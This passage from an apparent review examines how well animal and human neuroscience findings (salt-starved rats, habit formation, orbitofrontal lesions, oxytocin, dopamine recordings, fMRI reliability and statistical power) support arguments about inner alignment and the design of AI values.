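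Rats need to look for salt when they are short of it, and their genes had apparently given them that goal before they had ever needed it. *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (Byrnes, 2020) tried to explain how the brain could make this possible. Byrnes thought programmers might learn from how the genes managed this when working on inner alignment, the problem of making sure that an AI system pursues the goal its programmers meant to give it.

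Byrnes, like Filan, noted that past rewards couldn't explain the change. The rats couldn't have been imitating others, because they had never watched another rat approach the lever. Evolution couldn't have supplied a response to that lever, because the experimenters had chosen it arbitrarily. Byrnes proposed that one circuit learns to predict the taste of salt from activity in the cortex, and that an inborn circuit issues a reward when the first circuit predicts salt and the body is short of it. This was an early form of his Thought Assessors. An AI might have a similar module that detects what the system is thinking about and rewards it for thinking about the right things. Byrnes said he didn't know whether that would be a good design.

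The post made some errors in retelling the experiment. It described the rats as changing their behaviour "almost instantly upon injection", but the researchers tested them the next day, and the instant response was to the lever. More importantly, it treated the nibbling as a "foresighted plan" to get salt water. Byrnes corrected this in 2022, noting that nibbling was pointless because the lever never did anything, but Pope repeated the mistake with the sprayer. A rat may well be carrying out a plan when it goes to a source of salt, but gnawing a useless signal shows only that the signal has become attractive. *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* now opens with a notice that it contains "lots of mistakes and confusions" and sends readers to a post from 2024.

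In the comments, a researcher who had published a model of a related experiment by Berridge added a complication. In that experiment, rats normally liked moderately salty water and disliked very salty water. When short of salt, they liked both but still preferred the moderately salty water. If a single signal of salt need determined how much they valued salt, they should have preferred the very salty water. The commenter proposed that several separate systems regulate salt and that the brain adds up their signals. On two sets of data, a model of this kind predicted the results about as well as the earlier model, so there was no basis in those data for choosing between them.

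*Reward Bases* proposes another mechanism, in which the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by the body's current state. Changing the weight on salt from negative to positive would make the lever attractive at once, without any circuit that monitors thoughts in the cortex. Both accounts fit the rats' reversal, but engineers who copied this model would build something quite different from what Byrnes had in mind.

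### Rats that failed a similar test

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine describe experiments that seem to contradict the salt result. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Sugar water would have relieved thirst far better than dry pellets, but the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats had received both foods while thirsty beforehand, and they did prefer the lever. Apparently rats have to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is good in that state. Psychologists call this incentive learning. Robinson and Berridge mention similar failures with salt, in which salt-deprived rats didn't work for salt until they had tasted it again.

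The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Salt experiment | Sugar-water experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the body | Normal to short of salt | Hungry to thirsty |
| What the rat had to do | Nothing | Press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap |
| When the taste came | As the lever withdrew | After several further steps |
| What the researchers measured | Approach to a signal | Rate of pressing |
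| Behaviour in the new state | Changed at once | Changed only after relevant experience |

In 2024 Byrnes tried to reconcile the results. Dickinson had read an early draft and criticised it severely. Byrnes proposed that the brain makes two kinds of prediction. One is a general estimate of how well things are going, which the animal learns from experience and which can reach far into the future. The other is a specific prediction about the body, such as that a salty taste is coming, which inborn circuits evaluate by what the body needs now. Byrnes thinks specific predictions fade after a few seconds of delay or distraction. On his account, the rats strongly predicted the salt because it arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, but the sugar water came too long after the lever press for a strong prediction.

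This fits well with Balleine's 1992 observation that rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but didn't go on to open the flap in front of the food. Opening the flap was one step from eating, while pressing the lever was several steps away. A more systematic experiment in 1995 gave a similar pattern.

In a 1983 experiment that looks like a counterexample, salt-deprived rats pressed a lever more without having tasted salt again, even though they had to walk to the drink. But the lever had opened the door to salt water for half of these rats and to plain water for the other half, and both groups pressed equally often. Byrnes infers that the cage itself had come to predict salt, so the rats became generally excited and pressed whatever was there.

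This is a reasonable account, but Byrnes devised it after the results were known, and he says other explanations are possible. Salt need and thirst might work differently. The rats in the salt experiment might also have eaten slightly salty food at some time when they were slightly short of salt, and could have generalised from that experience. A better test would vary only the delay, delivering the salt immediately for some rats and ten seconds after the lever withdrew for others. Byrnes's account predicts that only the first group's lever would become strongly attractive.

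Byrnes's human evidence is an anecdote. Dickinson once ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily, drank too much wine, and was sick that evening. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, and felt ill only when he got close enough to see it. Byrnes took this to mean that a distant prospect doesn't trigger predictions about the body. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified, because some of these predictions seem to reach further ahead in humans. After actually gagging on the fruit, Dickinson would presumably have felt sick at the mere idea of it.

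### What would have to be shown in people

A human version of the salt experiment would need volunteers who had never been seriously short of sodium, which Robinson and Berridge think is true of most modern people. The researchers would pair an arbitrary picture with a disgustingly salty taste, induce a sodium deficiency under medical supervision, and show the picture again before the volunteers tasted salt again. If that picture immediately became attractive and pictures paired with sugar or nothing did not, people would have shown the same behaviour as the rats.

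Unlike rats, though, people may know what salt deficiency is. Someone told that their sodium is low could choose the picture simply because they know that salt would help. The researchers would therefore have to conceal who had received the drug and who a placebo, and measure reactions that people can't easily reason their way into, such as their first facial expression.

Success would still show only that people respond to salt as rats do. Byrnes's explanation requires a learned prediction of salt to reach an inborn circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. If he is right, blocking that route should remove the attraction to the picture but not the knowledge that it means salt. Researchers could try this in rats, but they could hardly do it in human volunteers.

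The claims that matter for alignment extend further, to abstract values. Pope's suggestion about religion requires a similar mechanism for awe, and an AI designer would want one that produced concern for other people. Receptors on the tongue can confirm or correct a circuit's prediction of salt within moments. Nobody has identified an equivalent for awe or for another person's welfare. The salt experiment supports the idea that inborn needs can change the appeal of learned signals, but until someone finds such an equivalent, it provides little evidence about abstract values.

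### Habits that people failed to form

Researchers have tested some animal findings in people. One of these findings bears on the baby in shard theory, whose first disposition, to reach for the pouch when it is in view, is close to a reflex. Reward can produce similar behaviour in rats. A rat with moderate training presses a lever less after experimenters make the food unappealing, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. After much more training, it keeps pressing anyway. Psychologists then call the behaviour a habit, because the situation triggers it whether or not the animal still wants the result.

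de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce this effect in people five times, with 304 participants in all. In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. On average, the students reduced their responses on that side by 74% and on the other side by only 2%, and the longer training didn't make them significantly less flexible.

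In the second experiment, which used unpleasant noises, 72 people practised 4, 48 or 96 times with each signal. Those with the most practice adjusted as well as those with the least. In the third experiment, 43 people earned pictures of coins and then learned that some of the coins had lost their value. They adjusted equally well whether they had seen a signal 32 times or 160 times.

The last two experiments, with 64 and 51 people, repeated the only published study in which extra training had produced habits in humans. In that study, 31 participants pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In the replication with 64 people, those who trained for one day pressed about 1,900 times on average, and those who trained for three days pressed about 8,600 times. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had eaten, to a similar degree. The smaller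 replication also did not find that extra training produced habits.

If the original effect were as large as published, 16 participants would be enough to detect it with 80% power. De Wit and colleagues distrusted an estimate from so small a study, so they planned groups large enough to detect an effect about half that size. Small samples alone therefore can't easily explain the failures. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also reports that repetition didn't make people's responses more habitual, though it did make the responses feel more automatic to them.

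These findings don't rule out habits in people. A few days of practice may be far too little to form one, and participants who have just watched an experimenter remove an electrode can easily keep that in mind. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn of the opposite error. When researchers fail to make a reward truly unappealing, they can mistake deliberate actions for habits, since a person who keeps pressing may still want the snack.

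The rat finding is also less dependable than textbook summaries suggest. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that, even after at least 100 training sessions of working for alcohol, pressed much less when the experimenters let them drink alcohol beforehand. Some of the difference between rats and people may therefore be due to the training schedule or the reward. A writer can safely say that rewarded behaviour sometimes outlasts the wish for the reward, but has no good basis for saying how much training this takes in a person, let alone in an AI system.

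### A cleaner way to damage a monkey's brain

A transfer can also fail because researchers misinterpreted the animal result. For decades, neuroscientists believed that the orbitofrontal cortex restrains impulses and emotions, partly because monkeys with damage to this area were slow to change their choices in the standard test of flexibility, called reversal learning. In this test, a monkey learns which of two objects hides food, and then the experimenter moves the food to the other object.

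The surgeons had removed the tissue by suction. This also cuts any nerve fibres that pass through or near the area on their way to somewhere else. Peter Rudebeck and colleagues (2013) instead injected a toxin that kills the local neurons and spares the passing fibres. Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, from the same laboratory, summarise the comparison. The monkeys in both groups had damage of similar extent and did the same tests on the same equipment:

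| Test | After suction | After the toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | Impaired | Normal |
| Reaching past a fake snake for food | Altered | Normal |
| Choosing less of a food after eating a lot of it | Impaired | Impaired |

So the orbitofrontal neurons seem necessary for tracking a food's current value, but not for the flexibility and emotional control that had made the area famous.

Eldridge and colleagues then looked for evidence of this fibre loss. They removed the orbitofrontal cortex by suction from one side of the brain in three macaques. They then stained the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides for an enzyme found at the ends of fibres that carry acetylcholine, a chemical messenger. The front part of the anterior cingulate had clearly less of the enzyme on the damaged side. The striatum, which gets most of its acetylcholine from local neurons, showed no difference. This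 supports the idea that suction damages distant areas by cutting the fibres that supply them with acetylcholine. But the researchers didn't test these animals' behaviour, so they haven't shown that losing these fibres causes the inflexibility.

The cleaner method hasn't settled the matter for mammals generally. *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals* notes that many studies of rodents and of New World monkeys, such as marmosets, find impaired reversal learning even after damage that spares the fibres. In *Measuring discrimination- and reversal learning in mouse models within 4 days*, for example, mice with such damage learned a first task normally but needed significantly more attempts after the reversal.

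The boundaries of the damaged area may matter too. *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function* reports brain scans of nine macaques before and after they learned reversal tasks. The changes were prominent at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, where it meets the insula, and also appeared in three other frontal regions. Someone arguing about human self-control could therefore cite a careful animal study for either position. Human injuries can't easily settle the disagreement, because strokes and accidents also destroy fibres passing through the damaged area.

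### Oxytocin in voles and in men

Sarma and Hay's list of inherited emotional systems links care to the hormone oxytocin. Much of the evidence on oxytocin and attachment comes from prairie voles, small North American rodents. According to *Lentiviral CRISPRa/i in the adult prairie vole brain*, researchers chose them because, unlike laboratory rats and mice, they form lasting pairs and both parents look after the young.

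The older experiments used drugs. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* recounts that female voles came to prefer a partner to a stranger after researchers infused oxytocin into their brains. A drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this preference from forming. The obvious conclusion was that voles can't bond without the oxytocin receptor, the molecule through which the hormone acts on neurons.

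Berendzen and colleagues (2023) tested this by using gene editing to breed voles with no working receptor. According to *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, by researchers who helped create these animals, the voles still preferred their partner after living together for a week. Both this result and the earlier drug results could be correct. The drug might also have acted on other receptors, or voles that lack the receptor from conception might develop another way to bond, which an adult has no time to do when a drug suddenly blocks it. Either way, voles can bond without the receptor, so the claim that attachment depends on it is wrong even for the species on which the argument was built.

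In the best-known human study, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported in 2005 that men who had inhaled oxytocin entrusted more money to a stranger. The men played a game in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Later results were mixed, but most of those studies left out the brief meeting that players had before the original game.

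Declerck and colleagues (2020) restored that detail in a study of 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp, described in the University of Antwerp's *What makes us trust another person?* Half the men inhaled oxytocin and half a placebo. The researchers had registered in advance their prediction that oxytocin would increase trust more when the men had met. The study had over 95% power but found no effect of oxytocin on trust among men who had met. Another replication, with 211 participants, also found no increase.

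When Declerck and colleagues explored their data further, they saw a hint that oxytocin might increase trust in generally distrustful men who had not met the other player. The hint held up in a proper test, which hints of this kind often don't. In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues followed a registered plan, recruited 359 distrustful men for an anonymous version of the game, and found that oxytocin increased trust by roughly 15%. Declerck was one of the researchers, so a test by an independent group would still be useful.

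The surviving claim is much narrower than the original, since it covers only distrustful men playing anonymously for money. Sending money to a stranger once is also so different from a vole staying with its mate for life that an effect on one would be weak evidence about the other, even if the same molecule were involved in both.

### Reward signals recorded in patients

The reward signal has transferred better to people. In monkeys, the firing of many dopamine neurons follows the prediction error δ. Suppose someone playing cards expects a deck to win 70% of the time. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a win gives an error of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and a loss gives 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. The same win from a deck that usually loses gives a larger error, so neurons that follow δ should respond more strongly.

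In 2009 Kareem Zaghloul and colleagues tested this in ten people with Parkinson's disease, who were awake while surgeons implanted electrodes to treat it. As the patients chose between decks of cards for imaginary money, the researchers recorded from neurons in the substantia nigra, a part of the upper brainstem that contains many dopamine neurons. The neurons fired more after unexpected wins than after unexpected losses. When the patients had expected the outcome, firing did not clearly differ between wins and losses. This is the pattern expected from the monkey recordings, in a corresponding structure and a fairly similar task.

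Kenneth Kishida and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine itself in the striatum of 17 patients playing an investment game, and found that its level didn't follow the prediction error alone. It also depended on how much better or worse the patients would have done with a different bet, so a win could produce a smaller signal if a larger bet would have won more. The two sets of recordings may differ because the firing of brainstem neurons doesn't fully determine how much dopamine reaches the striatum, or because the investment game drew attention to missed gains. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so neither group of patients had a typical reward system. Neither experiment tested whether the signal changed what the patients valued afterwards.

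## How far human brain imaging results can be trusted

The recordings from inside the brains of people playing cards or investing were possible only because the people were patients who already needed electrodes. In healthy people, researchers mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which needs no surgery and covers the whole brain. Most reports that a part of the human brain "lights up" for money, faces or guilt come from fMRI. But the scanner tracks blood rather than neurons, and researchers must make many choices to turn its measurements into a coloured map.

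### What the scanner measures

Active neurons use oxygen, which haemoglobin carries to them in the blood. Nearby blood vessels widen and bring in more fresh blood than the neurons need, so the region contains less oxygen-depleted haemoglobin than before. Oxygen-depleted haemoglobin is weakly magnetic and slightly reduces the scanner's signal, so the signal usually rises where neurons are active. Researchers call this the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

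The changes in BOLD signal are small. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 healthy people doing mental arithmetic. In the regions that responded, BOLD rose by about 0.4%, blood flow by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%. The BOLD response also takes around five seconds to peak, and a person may have several thoughts in that time.

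An fMRI scan divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, often two or three millimetres wide, and a voxel of cortex contains well over 100,000 neurons. Byrnes expects humans to have small groups of hypothalamic cells for inborn drives such as aggression and parenting. If they do, a single voxel could contain both kinds, and fMRI couldn't show which was active.

### When blood oxygen and oxygen use disagree

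Epp and colleagues wanted to know whether a rising signal always means that neurons are using more oxygen, and a falling one that they are using less. Their participants did arithmetic, recalled events from their own lives, did an easy control task and rested. As well as BOLD, the researchers measured blood flow and estimated what fraction of the oxygen the tissue was extracting from the blood. Together these give oxygen use:

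oxygen use = blood flow × oxygen in arterial blood × fraction extracted

Where the signal rose during arithmetic, blood flow increased by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%, so the fraction of oxygen extracted from the blood must have fallen by about 3% (1.031/1.065 ≈ 0.97). Blood therefore left these regions with more oxygen, as the usual account predicts. In voxels where the signal rose during the memory task but fell during arithmetic, blood flow hardly changed during arithmetic (−0.5%), but oxygen use rose by 1.7%. The tissue got the extra oxygen by extracting about 2% more from the blood. The signal therefore fell even though the neurons were probably working harder.

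Epp and colleagues compared arithmetic with the control task and found that oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to the signal in 31% of voxels where the signal rose and 66% of voxels where it fell. For the memory task, the figures were 12% and 54%.

A reanalysis of the same data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, attributes most of these conflicts to noise. Estimates of oxygen use combine several imprecise measurements, and they varied widely between participants. If oxygen use in a voxel truly rises by 1% and the estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the estimate will be negative about 37% of the time, and the voxel will then be wrongly counted as a conflict. When the reanalysis accounted for variation between participants, 77.2% of voxels showed no statistically significant change in oxygen use.

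In comments that eLife published with the reanalysis, one reviewer pointed out that a non-significant change isn't evidence that the signal and oxygen use agree, because the data may be too noisy to show a real change. Another noted that the reanalysis calculated oxygen use differently from Epp and colleagues, who had chosen their method to limit errors, and asked whether that difference explained some of the 77.2%. The 31% figure is probably too high, but nobody has shown what it should be.

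Separate evidence indicates that a fall in BOLD is hard to interpret. Epp and colleagues found no significant drop in oxygen use, even on average, in the regions where BOLD fell. *Task-evoked deactivations* reports that glucose use rose during a demanding task in parts of the cortex where BOLD stayed the same or fell. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS-fMRI* describes the origins of these falls as unclear, since some experiments link them to inhibition and others to large increases in neuronal activity. A rise in BOLD averaged over a region is therefore reasonable evidence that neurons there became more active, but a fall is weak evidence that they became less active.

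### From a raw scan to a reported activation

*The HCP multi-pipeline dataset* (2023) divides the analysis of a task scan into three stages. In preprocessing, researchers correct for head movements and distortions, and stretch each brain image to fit a standard template so that a given voxel covers roughly the same part of the brain in everyone. They usually also blur the images slightly to reduce noise.

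The researchers then model each person's signal separately. For an experiment in which people consider gambles, a simple model would be:

signal = b₀ + b₁ × possible gain + b₂ × possible loss + noise

Here b₀ is the response to any gamble at all, and b₁ is how much the signal rises with each extra unit of possible gain. The researchers delayed the predicted signal by several seconds, because the blood responds slowly, and then fit the model at every voxel.

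At the group stage, researchers test whether b₁ differs from zero on average across people. A brain contains more than 100,000 voxels, so testing each one at the usual 5% level would produce over 5,000 false positives even if gains had no effect anywhere. Researchers therefore set a stricter threshold and colour only the voxels that pass it. An uncoloured area may also have responded, but not strongly or consistently enough to pass.

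Researchers can reasonably disagree about many of these choices, such as how much to blur the images, how to model head movement, which software to use and how strict to make the threshold. Ten choices with two options each would allow 1,024 different analyses.

### Seventy teams and one set of scans

Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, measured how much these choices matter. They scanned 108 people who accepted or rejected gambles with a 50% chance of winning one sum of money and a 50% chance of losing another. For 54 participants, the possible losses were half the size of the possible gains, which should have made the two feel roughly equal because people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. For the other 54, gains and losses came from the same range. Earlier studies had used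 one of these two setups and reached conflicting results about how the brain responds to losses.

The researchers gave the scans to 70 teams, 69 of which included people who had published fMRI research. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses with its usual methods and answer yes or no to each. The hypotheses concerned three regions that often appear in accounts of value: the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes; the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum; and the amygdala, which some researchers expected to respond to losses because of its links with negative emotion.

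The table shows the share of teams that found a significant effect, along with the average forecasts of that share by researchers on the teams and by other researchers.

| Hypothesis | Range of losses | Teams answering yes | Forecast by team members | Forecast by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. vmPFC signal rises with gains | Half of gains | 37.1% | 81% | 73% |
| 2. vmPFC signal rises with gains | Same as gains | 21.4% | 75% | 73% |
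| 3. Ventral striatum signal rises with gains | Half of gains | 22.9% | 74% | 88% |
| 4. Ventral striatum signal rises with gains | Same as gains | 32.9% | 79% | 88% |
| 5. vmPFC signal falls as losses grow | Half of gains | 84.3% | 95% | 69% |
| 6. vmPFC signal falls as losses grow | Same as gains | 32.9% | 81% | 69% |
| 7. Amygdala signal rises with losses | Half of gains | 5.7% | 7% | 56% |
| 8. Amygdala signal rises with losses | Same as gains | 5.7% | 27% | 58% |
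| 9. Amygdala responds more to losses in the same-range group | Both groups | 5.7% | 19% | 48% |

The teams largely agreed on four of the nine hypotheses, answering yes to one and no to the three about the amygdala. On each of the other five, between a fifth and nearly two-fifths of the teams answered yes. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. For every hypothesis, at least four teams found a significant effect, so a reader who saw only one of those analyses could have thought the hypothesis was established.

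No two teams used the same analysis. Teams whose statistical maps were smoother were more likely to report an effect, and deliberate blurring was only one source of that smoothness. The choice of software and the correction for multiple tests also seemed to matter, but the evidence was less consistent. Some teams made mistakes. Seven produced maps for hypotheses 1 and 3 that ran opposite to most of the others, and four of the seven had used models that didn't properly separate the effect of gains (b₁ in the equation above) from the response to gambling in general (b₀).

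Before thresholding, most teams' maps for each hypothesis were fairly similar, more so than their answers. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps, taking into account that they all came from the same scans, and found support for hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6, although most teams had answered no to three of those four. Counting how many analyses reached significance can therefore give the wrong answer, because several weak effects in the same direction can together provide good evidence.

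The result for Hypothesis 5, which had the most support, shows that the blood signal in the vmPFC fell as possible losses grew. It doesn't necessarily show that the neurons there became less active, because it is uncertain what such a fall means.

### Overoptimistic forecasts

The forecasts in the table came from two prediction markets, which Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran while the teams' results were still confidential. Each participant received tokens worth $50 to trade on the share of teams that would answer yes to each hypothesis, and earned more by trading accurately. One market had 83 active traders from the teams, who knew their own team's results, and the other had 65 researchers who hadn't taken part.

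Both groups expected far more positive results than the teams reported. On average, 28% of teams answered yes to a hypothesis, but the team members had predicted 60% and the other group 69%. All 18 forecasts except the team members' forecast for hypothesis 7 fell outside the 95% confidence interval for the true share.

The team members did rank the hypotheses almost perfectly from least to most supported (a correlation of 0.96). For non-members the correlation was 0.55, which was not statistically significant with only nine hypotheses. When the teams submitted their answers, they were also fairly confident that other teams would get similar results. They rated the expected similarity on a scale from 1 to 10, and the median was 7 or 8 for every hypothesis, including those on which the teams turned out to be quite divided.

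### What later analyses added

Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, argue that thresholds make brain imaging look less reproducible than it is. If one team's statistic is just above the threshold and another's is just below it, one map shows a coloured region and the other shows nothing, although the results are almost identical. They recommend showing weaker results faintly instead of hiding them, and cite an earlier reanalysis that found the 70 teams' maps were more consistent than people had realised. In one of their examples, the usual map shows a single active patch on the right side of the brain, so a reader might wrongly conclude that only the right side was involved. The map that includes weaker results also shows a similar but fainter response on the left.

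This is a good argument for publishing complete maps, but it gives little reassurance to someone who has only read that "the striatum responds to gains". The 70 teams disagreed about claims of that kind. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same thresholds and region definitions to every team's map, the answers varied about as much as before, so the disagreement was not only about where to put the threshold.

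Combining many analyses requires care, because 55 analyses of one set of scans aren't 55 experiments. Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025), in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, developed ways of allowing for this, and applied them to maps from 55 of the teams. If K maps all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their combined statistic at a voxel is:

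Z = average z / √((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K)

Suppose all 55 maps give z = 1, which is well short of significance. Wrongly treating them as independent (ρ = 0) gives a combined Z of 7.4, which looks like overwhelming evidence. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined Z is only 1.4.

By late 2025, researchers had reproduced only a limited number of the 70 original analyses, partly because the teams' written descriptions left out so much, according to Le Bartz Lyan, Temple and colleagues (2026) in *Controlling Variability in Neuroimaging Analysis Pipelines with Software Product Lines*. Le Bartz Lyan and colleagues ran three of the analyses with different software versions and different kinds of processor, and the values in the maps changed by at most 0.01. All three used the same main software package, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of larger differences in method.

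Other datasets have produced similar results. An erratum to *Exploring the impact of analysis software on task fMRI results* compares the maps from three published studies with reanalyses of the same data. Every major area of activation in the original studies reappeared, but the details varied substantially. Giving many teams the same data has also revealed disagreement outside fMRI. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 groups analysed infrared light recordings, which also track blood oxygen. At least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about group averages. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams tested one hypothesis without using any brain data. A quarter of their estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Disagreement between analysts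 therefore doesn't justify distrusting fMRI in particular, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single analysis.

### Low power and the chance that a positive result is true

A study can also mislead because it is too small. In *Power failure* (2013), Katherine Button and colleagues estimated the statistical power of 730 neuroscience studies, using 49 meta-analyses to judge how large the real effects were. The median power was 21%, so a typical study would have missed a real effect about four times out of five.

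Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. The share of positive results that are true, known as the positive predictive value (PPV), is:

PPV = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

Here α is the false-positive rate, and R is the odds that a hypothesis is true before anyone tests it. If R is 0.25, there is one true hypothesis for every four false ones. With α at 0.05 and power at 0.21:

PPV = (0.21 × 0.25) / (0.21 × 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.0525 / 0.1025 ≈ 0.51

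With power at 0.8, the PPV would be 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.80. If 500 hypotheses are tested and 100 are true, the 400 false ones produce 20 false positives at either level of power. Studies with 21% power add 21 true positives, while studies with 80% power add 80. So a positive result from the studies with 21% power is about as likely to be false as true.

The formula assumes that researchers settle on one analysis in advance. If they try several and report the one that gives a positive result, the false-positive rate (α) rises. If α were 0.2 instead of 0.05, even studies with 80% power would have a PPV of only 0.50. The 70 teams' results show how much room researchers have to do this, although those teams had no reason to search for a positive result.

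Published estimates from small studies also tend to be too large, because when a real effect is modest, a small study can reach statistical significance only if chance makes the effect look bigger.

The 21% figure isn't specific to fMRI. Button and colleagues separately examined 461 studies that used brain scans to compare the volume of brain structures and found a median power of 8%, but those studies measured anatomy, not activity. Camilla Nord and colleagues reanalysed the 730 studies in 2017 and found that some groups of studies had very low power and others had high power. It is therefore better to estimate the power of the particular study one wants to use than to assume it is 21%.

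### Differences between people

Some arguments need more than an average response. If someone claims that people with a stronger response in the striatum are more selfish, the scanner has to measure each person's response well enough to rank people by it. One can check this by scanning the same people twice and seeing whether the ranking stays the same. The usual measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

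reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance from measurement error)

In *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (2020), Maxwell Elliott and colleagues combined 90 earlier experiments, with 1,008 participants in total, and found an average reliability of about 0.40, which psychologists usually consider poor. They also analysed repeat scans from two large projects, covering 11 common tasks, and found reliabilities between 0.07 and 0.49 in the regions that the tasks are supposed to engage.

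A task can have poor reliability and still produce a very dependable average. Suppose people's true responses average 1 unit, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between people, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.12. Almost everyone will show a clear response, but the reliability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0144), or about 0.41, so more than half of the variation between people's scores is error. Researchers often choose tasks because nearly everyone responds the same way, which makes those tasks unsuitable for measuring differences between people.

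Poor reliability also makes real relationships harder to detect. The correlation researchers can expect to observe is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation between a brain response and generosity is 0.3, and the reliabilities are 0.4 for the scan and 0.8 for the questionnaire measuring generosity, the observed correlation will be about 0.17. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 85 people, but detecting one of 0.17 takes about 270.

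Even with better measurements, many of these correlations may be very small. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022), Scott Marek and colleagues used scans of about 50,000 people from three large datasets to compare the thickness of the cortex, and the way activity in different regions rises and falls together, with traits such as mental ability and psychiatric symptoms. The median correlation was about 0.01, and the largest that replicated was about 0.16.

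The typical imaging study at the time had about 25 participants. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size could report a true correlation of 0.16 as significant only by greatly overestimating it. Researchers would need about 300 people to detect a correlation of 0.16 reliably in a single planned test, and about 2,200 to detect one of 0.06. Searching the whole brain requires even more people, because the significance threshold has to be stricter.

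### Averages and long recordings

These results count against small studies of how people differ, but much less against studies of what people have in common. Elliott and colleagues also stressed that many of the tasks they examined produce robust average responses. An experiment that compares the same people's responses to faces and houses doesn't require ranking those people, and if the difference between responses is large, a few dozen participants may be enough.

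Researchers can also collect far more data from each person. Evan Gordon and colleagues (2017) scanned ten people for about eleven hours each and produced a detailed map of each person's brain. The maps showed features that disappear when researchers average many people's scans, because their locations differ slightly between brains. Ten people are too few to estimate how common a feature is in the population, but a feature that appears in each of the ten separately is unlikely to be an accident of the analysis.

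With enough scanning, almost the whole brain responds to a task. Javier Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues (2012) scanned three people repeatedly as they did a simple visual task. After averaging 100 runs for each person, they found signals that followed the task's timing in more than 95% of the brain. So whether a region is "active" may depend largely on how much data the researchers collected, and the size of the response is more informative.

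Longer scans also help in studies of individual differences. Leon Ooi and colleagues reported in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (2025) that, for scans of up to about 20 minutes, doubling the length improves predictions of people's traits about as much as doubling the number of participants. They found scans of about 30 minutes the most economical on average. Tamas Spisak and colleagues (2023) replied to Marek's group that, for some traits, methods that combine information from many parts of the brain can give replicable results with a few hundred people or fewer. Studies therefore don't always need thousands of participants, but 25 are still far too few for most claims about how brains relate to personality.

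### Which alignment arguments rest on imaging

The evidence listed in shard theory's appendix includes no brain imaging, so the case for reinforcement learning in the brain would be almost as strong if fMRI were worthless. But most of that evidence comes from animals, and animal experiments can also have low statistical power. Button and colleagues estimated the power of rat and mouse studies at 18% for one kind of maze and 31% for another.

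Imaging matters more in the dispute over whether learned concepts have a fixed location in the brain. Researchers used fMRI to find regions that respond to Pokémon characters, and to show that the face area responds to sounds in blind people. These studies compare each person's responses to different stimuli, so Marek's warning about traits doesn't apply to them. Their main risks are small samples and the choice of threshold. A writer can reduce these risks by checking whether several laboratories found the same result.

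Pope's comparison between brains and language models also relies partly on fMRI. In such studies, researchers typically learn to predict brain recordings from a model's internal activity, then test the predictions on new recordings, which guards against some kinds of wishful analysis. But fMRI measures a blood signal that changes slowly compared with speech, so a good match doesn't show that the brain processes each word in the same way as the model.

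The proposal to train AI models directly on human brain recordings, including recordings from regions that assign value, is the most vulnerable to these problems if developers use fMRI. They could avoid thresholds by using the full signal, but they would still have to choose how to clean it, and errors from the cleaning would end up in the training data. They would also have to decide what a falling signal in the vmPFC means. If the AI only needs to learn which outcomes people generally prefer, averaging over many people would remove much of the noise. If it has to learn what a particular person values, a reliability of 0.4 is far too low, and asking the person would probably work better.

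## What activity or damage in a brain region can show

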